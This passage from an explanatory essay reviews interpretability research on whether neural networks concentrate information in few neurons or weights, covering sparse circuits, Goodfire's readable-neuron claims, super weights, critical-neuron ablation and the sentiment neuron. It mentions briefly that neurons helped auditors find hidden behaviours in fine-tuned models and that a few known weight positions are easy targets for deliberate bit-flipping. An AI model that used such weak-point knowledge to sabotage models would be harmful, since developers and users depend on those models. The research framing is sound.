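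These tests are good but not conclusive. Gao and colleagues would have preferred the stricter resample ablation but found it much harder for a circuit to pass. They also rescaled each pruned model's final scores before measuring its loss, and say it is unclear whether that is principled in general.

On the other hand, they had a good reason not to replace each value with one from a paired prompt. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them leaves the name untouched, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part.

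### A circuit with 12 nodes

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
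2. In a later layer, an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies a "value" mostly from the tokens that match best. Here the key comes from the quote detector and the value comes from the quote type classifier.

The query is practically constant, so the head always looks for a quotation mark. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one. To check that the query could be treated as constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the training text, and the model's loss hardly changed.

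The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take that as a sign that someone could have found the circuit by following connections, without any examples of the task. The names also describe the nodes fairly well outside the task. Some nodes are exactly monosemantic over the whole training text, though others are not.

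This is close to a best case. The researchers chose tasks that looked simple and interpreted three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day of a researcher's time. The circuit for tracking whether a variable is a set or a string was harder. It seems to copy the variable's name to where the variable was assigned its value, and later use the name to look up that value. Its channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit may be difficult to understand without task-specific data.

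### The bracket-counting failure

The most persuasive result is the circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In simplified form it has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The first part detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far and writes the average to one channel of the residual stream, as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares that measure with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the measure is above it and one otherwise.

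An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and with one otherwise. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one opening bracket among ten tokens averages 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistakenly close it with only one bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment before the flat list should cause the opposite mistake, since two brackets among eleven tokens average about 0.18.

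| Example | Opening brackets / tokens | Average | Brackets the circuit writes | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 / 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Short flat list | 1 / 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Long nested list | 2 / 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 / 11 | 0.18 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers in the table are invented, but Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the real model. The failure on long lists appeared in both the full network and the pruned circuit, and it closely followed the strength of the nesting signal. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

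The dense models had the same weakness, but nobody had a readable circuit to show where to look for it. In this case, at least, that is evidence against the objection that a concentrated model is easy to understand only because it relies on crude shortcuts that a distributed model would avoid. The explanation also predicted errors on inputs that had played no part in producing it, which is a much harder test than checking that it sounds right.

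A cautious reader might not rely too heavily on this one example. A dense model can make the same mistake for a different reason, so the shared failure is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The circuit description is also incomplete. The researchers removed some components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition if done carelessly, although they checked that the removed parts were redundant here. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components missing from the simplified description have another 1,217.

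### Cost, scale and what circuit size leaves out

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Some of this gap comes from poor optimisation, which could improve. Much of it comes from hardware, because modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but slow down when the nonzero numbers are scattered. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the most advanced systems.

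Making the weights sparser without changing the total number of parameters shrinks the circuits but raises the loss on the training text. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and lower loss. However, Gao and colleagues could not get far beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect complex behaviours in more capable models to involve very large circuits, and they say some behaviours may have no simple description.

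The case for concentration therefore depends on sparse models helping to explain dense ones, not on replacing them, and the evidence that they can is preliminary. Tokens that are hard for dense models tend to be hard for sparse models too, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect.

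The deepest objection is that a small circuit can still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". In one experiment, they replaced each feature in a circuit with a version that could only be on or off, and measured how much performance suffered. If performance holds up, explaining the circuit only requires explaining when each feature is on. Otherwise, it also requires explaining how strongly each feature responds. Sparser weights gave smaller circuits, but the replacement generally hurt performance more in those circuits, so sparsity made the models easier to interpret by one reasonable standard and harder by another.

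That doesn't refute the view, because some features with several levels are still easy to understand. One node in the bracket circuit has three levels, for tokens outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. But it does mean that a circuit 16 times smaller isn't necessarily 16 times easier to understand.

### Reading the neurons of ordinary models

In 2026, researchers at the AI startup Goodfire argued that ordinary models may be interpretable without special training. Cammarata presents this as "a working hypothesis" in his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and he now thinks he and others misread it.

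The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now says the neuron responds to a V shape shared by both. He also revisits a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later use, and says that no later neuron reads that combination back out.

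Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, leaving its size and training data unchanged. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the improved version's last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than arbitrary mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for different cars. The theory of superposition suggests that a shortage of neurons would instead have filled the small versions with arbitrary mixtures.

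For language models, he proposes that most neurons that look polysemantic started with a single concept and expanded from there. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

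Those percentages are rough, as Cammarata acknowledges, because they depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. An automated study that he started at OpenAI in 2023 rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Better models and tools could explain much of the difference, but a more forgiving standard could explain some of it.

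*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the strongest activations are nearly sufficient by themselves. This is evidence of concentration within each prediction, but the neurons that matter can differ from token to token.

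They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token. Putting these guesses in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered after ablating the neuron.
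- **Writing new inputs.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is probably the easiest of these tests, because even a vague description of a neuron for Colorado would separate passages about Colorado from random text. The other two are harder because simulation checks whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses, at least where the neuron is strongly active, and writing new inputs checks whether the description holds beyond the examples it was based on. These tests also help guard against the plausible but empty explanations described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

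### Replies to Goodfire

Reactions to the essay ranged from enthusiasm to irritation. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

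The most useful reply tested the sparsity result on other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one has to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have far more neurons to begin with, so the *number* they needed went up:

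| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Gini coefficient and the effective number can disagree in the same way. The argument for interpretability depends on how many neurons a person would have to examine. By that standard, larger models are getting harder to read, even though they look more concentrated when concentration is measured as a percentage.

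inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves out one expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left this shared expert untouched. Once it counts, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule rather than 7.8%. If all the neurons compete in a single ranking, it needs 12%. That is a real correction, although 12% is still well below the share any of the Gemma models needed.

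The router may also explain some of the apparent cleanness, because it has already sorted the tokens on which an expert's neurons look very selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It isn't clear that this applies to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

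A defender of the neuron view could reasonably reply that the counts in the table cover everything a model needs to predict a token of ordinary text almost as well as before, whereas an explanation usually concerns one behaviour, which may need far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries, and they trace circuits directly on neurons. Cammarata also expects AI agents to do much of the reading. If they can do it reliably, an explanation no longer has to be short enough for one person to check, but concentration then matters less.

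Another worry is which text researchers test their explanations on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is meant to warn people about unexpected behaviour, so explaining what a model does on ordinary documents is only the easy part. The post recommends also testing explanations on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would. The bracket circuit meets something like this standard, since nothing about a long list suggests that the model will miscount its brackets.

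Other researchers have found neurons fairly readable when they look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds both to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to the Gospel writer John, and each time makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron would look polysemantic from its inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

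Their results on factual recall complicate the argument from concentration, though. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the facts were not concentrated. Yet those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still make sense of them. If that holds up, having few parts makes an explanation shorter but isn't necessary for one.

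Readable neurons have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. This method generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were also about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

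## The case that concentration makes networks fragile

The idea that spreading information out protects a network is older than deep learning. In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, compared two ways of storing knowledge. A local representation gives each item its own unit, so losing a unit erases one item completely. A distributed representation stores each item as a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns, so losing one makes many items slightly less accurate. Connectionists called this gentler decline graceful degradation, and thought it resembled the way brains usually cope with losing a few cells.

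Spreading information across features protects a network only if its output is also far enough above the threshold. Readout B can lose any four of its ten equally weighted features because its output is 10 and the threshold is 5. If the threshold were 9.5, losing any one feature would make the answer wrong, even though B would be just as distributed.

If this argument is right, removing a concentrated network's top few features should make its performance collapse, while removing the same number at random should usually have little effect. The video probe that relied heavily on about ten dictionary entries would be an example. In a distributed network with some redundancy, performance should fall slowly whether researchers remove the top features or random ones.

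If this argument is right, networks that tolerate ablation should also generalise better, meaning that they perform better on inputs that were not in the training data. A network that works only when every part is exactly right has probably fitted the quirks of its training examples.

### Networks that memorise

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested the link with generalisation. To get networks that had learned nothing general, they shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data. A picture of a frog might then be labelled "truck", and a network can learn that label only by memorising the example. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet.

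They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and recorded accuracy on the training data. Test accuracy would not have been useful, because a network that has memorised random labels cannot predict new ones. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always make the decline faster. Adding random noise to every unit had a similar effect on the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, so the result doesn't depend on removing whole units.

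Shuffled labels are artificial, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and measured the area under each ablation curve. The rank correlation between this area and test accuracy was 0.914, so ablation could identify a good network without any test data. When the researchers repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations and chose the one with the largest area, it was among the five best 83% of the time.

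The correlation does not prove that tolerating ablation makes a network generalise, since the training settings could easily have affected both. A bigger problem with using these results against concentration is that random ablation doesn't measure it. Morcos and colleagues expected memorising networks to use *more* directions than other networks, because memorising arbitrary labels takes more capacity than learning a rule. A random removal would then be more likely to hit something important.

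Suppose one network depends on 5 particular units out of 100, and another depends on 50. If we remove ten units at random, the first network keeps all the units it depends on 58% of the time, and the second does so about once in 1,700 tries. The more concentrated network is far more robust by this test. So the 2018 results are good evidence that networks that tolerate little random damage generalise badly, but only weak evidence about networks that depend on a few features.

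### Dropout, batch normalisation and selective units

Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, may not make a network robust to losing more than that fraction. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a network could still memorise its training data by storing just enough copies of the information to survive dropout. Their ablation curves for handwritten digits fit this idea. Networks trained with dropout of 10%, 20% or 30% lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on true labels.

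CIFAR-10 networks that used batch normalisation were consistently more robust to ablation than networks that did not, even though the method has no obvious connection with losing units. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of examples. Units in the networks that used it also had much lower class selectivity, meaning they responded less exclusively to one class.

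The networks with less class information concentrated in single units were harder to break, which seems to support the fragility view. But removing selective units did not do the most damage, as it should have if they were the weak points. In the digit networks, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

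### Outlier dimensions in BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) showed that the damage from removing parts of a language model depends heavily on which parts researchers remove. Many earlier studies had removed large parts of language models with little loss of performance, which made the models seem robust.

BERT is a model that fills in missing words. Each layer of its standard version outputs 768 numbers for every token, and the layer's last step multiplies each number by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for dimensions where both parameters were extreme in at least half the layers, and found two. Disabling both dimensions throughout the model requires setting only 48 parameters to zero.

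They fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on each of a set of standard language tasks and then disabled the two dimensions. On a test of how similar two sentences are in meaning, its score fell 44.1 points, from 88.8 to 44.7. The smallest drop across nine test sets was 8.6 points. Disabling two random dimensions lowered the score by at most 1.1 points on any of them. These results fit the fragility view, which predicts that performance falls steeply when the disabled dimensions are targeted and barely changes when they are chosen at random.

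The damage was much smaller when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the same two dimensions *before* fine-tuning. BERT then learned the tasks without them and lost at most 2.9 points. A network can therefore have a severe weak point in a few dimensions, whatever they encode, even when it could have learned to perform about as well without them.

### Small sets of critical neurons

Later work found more extreme cases in much larger models. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would wreck the model. Their search had two stages:

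1. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the input text, 100 times over, and rank neurons by how much their activations change on average.
2. Set neurons to zero from the top of the ranking, one more at a time, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

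Removing three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B and by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B. Qin and colleagues also tested three models of about 70 billion parameters on seven benchmarks after removing neurons, and each model scored zero on all of them. Two of these models answered simple questions with strings of slashes.

Some models collapsed less severely. The critical sets ranged from 3 to 45 neurons. Qwen2.5-32B had the largest set, yet its perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101. When the researchers required a hundredfold rise instead, they found no set that produced one among this model's top 1,000 neurons.

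In the three large models, removing up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, or by the size of their activations or gradients, did far less damage than removing the handful in the critical set. A researcher who used only the first three methods might have concluded that performance declines gradually as neurons are removed.

For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues removed every possible combination of the four critical neurons:

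| Critical neurons removed | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The four neurons in the table look more like backups for one another, since any one of them is enough to prevent a collapse. Qin and colleagues suggest that they form a tightly coupled circuit, in which each depends critically on the others. That fits the table less well, because removing one neuron should then disable the whole set.

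If that is right, these models are both concentrated and redundant, because they depend on a tiny set of neurons that can largely replace each other. This redundancy protects a model from losing a single neuron, but performance still drops suddenly once the last backup is gone. Researchers can easily miss this weakness when they remove neurons one at a time.

Models that process images as well as text can also have weak points of this kind. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested two models of about 7 billion parameters that describe pictures. Removing five neurons from one type of component stopped LLaVA-1.5 from producing any text, but the same result in InstructBLIP required removing between 1,200 and 10,600, depending on the kind of object in the picture. This could be a real difference in concentration. However,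 Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient, so their ranking may have been better at finding the critical neurons in LLaVA.

A network can also depend heavily on a small set of individual weights. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight changed by a given percentage. Removing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or one in every two million, brought Llama-3.2-3B's performance close to zero on most of their tests of coding, maths and common sense. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did less damage.

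### Super weights

In some models, removing a single weight can severely damage performance. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211, and average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, about what guessing would give. When they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the one they kept, perplexity rose only to 6.1 and accuracy fell by less than one point.

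Yu and colleagues traced the effect through the model:

1. In an early layer, one neuron becomes unusually active.
2. The super weight multiplies that activation and adds the result to one channel of the residual stream. The product is so large that it swamps everything else in the channel, which creates a "super activation".
3. Later layers add to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so the super activation continues through the rest of the model at the same size.
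4. At the output, its effect is to make very common tokens such as "the" and the comma less likely.

The researchers told the model that summer is hot and asked it to continue a sentence about winter. The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring only the super activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also have some other effect.

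The super activation has the same size and position whatever the prompt, so it carries almost no information about the input, and mean ablation would barely change it. Zeroing the weight removes a constant that the later layers depend on to work normally. This is a weak point, but it isn't quite what people usually mean when they say a prediction rests on a few features of the input.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (July 2026) tried to replicate the result in ten models. For five, they used super-weight positions that Yu and colleagues had published. For the other five, which had no published positions, they removed the two largest weights from the part of the network where super weights usually occur.

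| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Published positions | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | Published positions | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | Published positions | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | Published positions | 1 | 8.1 | Infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | Published positions | 3 | 7.4 | Infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Size | 2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
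| Llama-3.2-3B | Size | 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Size | 2 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Size | 2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Size | 2 | 24.1 | 24.0 |

The upper half of the table shows a clear replication. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on school science questions fell from 61% to 27%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B still answered 60% of the same questions correctly, despite an even larger rise in perplexity. Apparently, a damaged model can still pick the best of four given answers when it can no longer predict ordinary text.

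Subramanian and colleagues interpret the lower half as evidence that super weights are not universal. That conclusion seems too strong, because the models and the selection method changed together. Size was already a doubtful guide to finding super weights, because Yu and colleagues had removed thousands of the largest weights from Llama-7B with little effect. Size relative to neighbouring weights may work better. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule that selects weights at least 1,000 times larger than the median in their column. The rule recovers the published positions in three Llama models.

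Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in three of the five unaffected models, or in close variants of them. The two Llama-3.2 models kept working after the loss of any three of their four critical neurons, but not after the loss of all four. If their important weights have backups too, removing two weights might have no effect even if both were important. So the lower half of the table mostly shows that choosing weights by size is a bad way to find weak points.

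### Damage in real use

Nobody deletes neurons from a model in ordinary use, but several things that happen to real models resemble ablation, so this fragility could matter in practice.

Developers prune a model by setting weights to zero or removing whole components, which makes it cheaper to run. They try to remove parts that matter little, but a method that misjudges importance could remove one the model depends on. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in mixture-of-experts models, so pruning entire experts could do serious damage if it removes one of these.

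Quantisation, which is also common, stores each weight with fewer bits, so it changes nearly every weight slightly rather than removing a few. Outliers make this harder to do accurately. Suppose a block of weights lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and we round each one to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values. The values are about 0.013 apart. If the block also contains a single weight of 2, the 16 values have to cover the range from −0.1 to 2, so they are 0.14 apart, and every ordinary weight in the block is rounded to either −0.1 or 0.04.

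Developers could shrink the outlier instead, but that could ruin the model if the outlier is a super weight. Concentration does measurable harm in practice. In Llama-2-7B, a single column containing a super weight accounted for 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss from one quantisation method, according to *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*.

The problem is easy to prevent, however. Yu and colleagues kept the super weight at full precision and limited the size of the other outliers, which made simple rounding work much better. The problem may also be avoidable during training. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* cites research that greatly reduced or eliminated such outliers by changing the attention mechanism.

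A model can be both extremely fragile under ablation and unusually robust to compression. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In roughly the first half of the model's layers, one channel has a very large activation at every token. Removing that channel cut LLaDA's score on a small set of school maths problems from 83% to zero, and the model answered one question by repeating the word "buy". Removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly the same architecture, lowered its score by only four points.

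LLaDA was more fragile than Llama under ablation, but it withstood compression better. Storing the weights with 3 bits reduced LLaDA's maths performance by 1.8% and Llama's by 64.7%. LLaDA also did better when Conzelmann and colleagues pruned half the weights in each model. They attribute this to redundancy in LLaDA's other channels and to a pruning method that protects weights attached to large activations. The dominant channel is a severe weak point, but ordinary compression mostly damages other parts of the model, which are more redundant.

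Fine-tuning resembles ablation less closely, because it usually adjusts many weights together. It seems to leave weak points in the same places. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions after models were trained to follow instructions, and Qin and colleagues collapsed several related versions of the same models by removing the same neurons. Fine-tuning a damaged model can also repair it, as it largely did for BERT.

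Subramanian and colleagues found that fine-tuning only a model's most extreme weights can severely damage it. When they trained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights in OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once. Few developers would fine-tune a model this way, but the result suggests that the most important weights may not be the best ones to adjust.

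Hardware faults are the closest thing to accidental ablation. A memory fault can flip one bit of a stored weight at random, but the chance that it hits Llama-7B's single super weight is about one in 7 billion. The fault is more likely to create a new outlier. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. Such a flip adds a large value instead of removing one, so spreading information across more features wouldn't necessarily protect against it. Concentration matters more if somebody can choose which bits to flip, because a few known positions are much easier to attack than thousands of weights that each matter a little.

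## The case that concentration in single units settles neither question

The arguments for readability and for fragility both depend on finding the parts that matter and counting them. Some researchers think single units are the wrong parts to count. In their view, a network stores most of its information as patterns across many units, so knowing what one unit responds to reveals little about how the network works or how easily it breaks.

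If this view is right, a network should often still work without a unit that looks important, and researchers should be able to train good networks in which hardly any unit favours one class. Many different subsets of a layer should also carry nearly the same information. The main experiments testing these predictions, from 2017 to 2023, used image classifiers and language models that are small by today's standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of the view and contradicts others.

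### The sentiment neuron

The most famous unit in this debate comes from a language model described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the model on 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which were positive. The model read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updated a list of 4,096 numbers, and used the list to predict the next byte.

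The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 numbers to detect sentiment. OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a blog post about the discovery, says that the classifier used surprisingly few of these units and relied mostly on one. A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of full-length film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. The unit also influenced what the model wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at a positive value, the model produced favourable reviews, and when they held it at a negative value, the model produced mostly complaints.

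Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the unit and trained the classifier again. They measured accuracy on four sets of reviews:

| Units available to the classifier | Film-review sentences | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
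| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on one set accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on film-review sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

The two papers can be reconciled. One unit out of 4,096 performed within about three points of the full set, so it holds a lot of information about sentiment. The other units hold enough of the same information to replace it. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after removing the unit, so they measured this redundancy, not how much the original classifier relied on that unit.

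### Training against class selectivity

Removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. The rest of the network learned to work with each unit present, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect that adjustment. If accuracy doesn't drop, another unit may hold the same information. Amjad and colleagues, for example, found in 2018 that removing selective units one at a time made them seem unimportant, while removing them in groups made them seem mildly useful.

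Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, got round this by controlling how much selectivity a network learned. They added a term, called a regulariser, to the training loss:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log(ŷ_c) − α μ_SI

μ_SI = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U) Σ_u SI_u

The sum over classes c is the ordinary classification loss, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. SI_u is the class selectivity index of unit u. The second line averages the index over the U units in each layer and then over the L layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. If one layer has two units scoring 0.2 and 0.4, and the next has four units all scoring 0.6, the layer averages are 0.3 and 0.6, so μ_SI is 0.45.

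The number α sets the direction and strength of the pressure on selectivity. In the example network, α = −1 raises the loss by 0.45, so training favours less selective units, while α = 1 lowers the loss by 0.45 and favours more selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, which has to be selective to classify inputs.

They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. ResNet18, ResNet20 and VGG16 are standard convolutional designs. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

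| Network and images | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Up 2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | Down about 1 point |

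Reducing selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 51.57% to 53.60%, which suggests that the network normally learns more selectivity than is best for accuracy. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. In ResNet20, increasing selectivity also made some units stop responding to any image, which might have explained the lower accuracy. But accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos changed the activation function to prevent this.

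This is strong evidence that an image classifier can work well without selective units, but weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, which learn selective units and may use them. The experiment also varied class selectivity, not the number of units a prediction depends on, and accuracy on intact networks can't show how ablation would affect them. In follow-up work, lower selectivity helped with some kinds of damaged input and hurt with others.

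### Whether the selectivity had only moved

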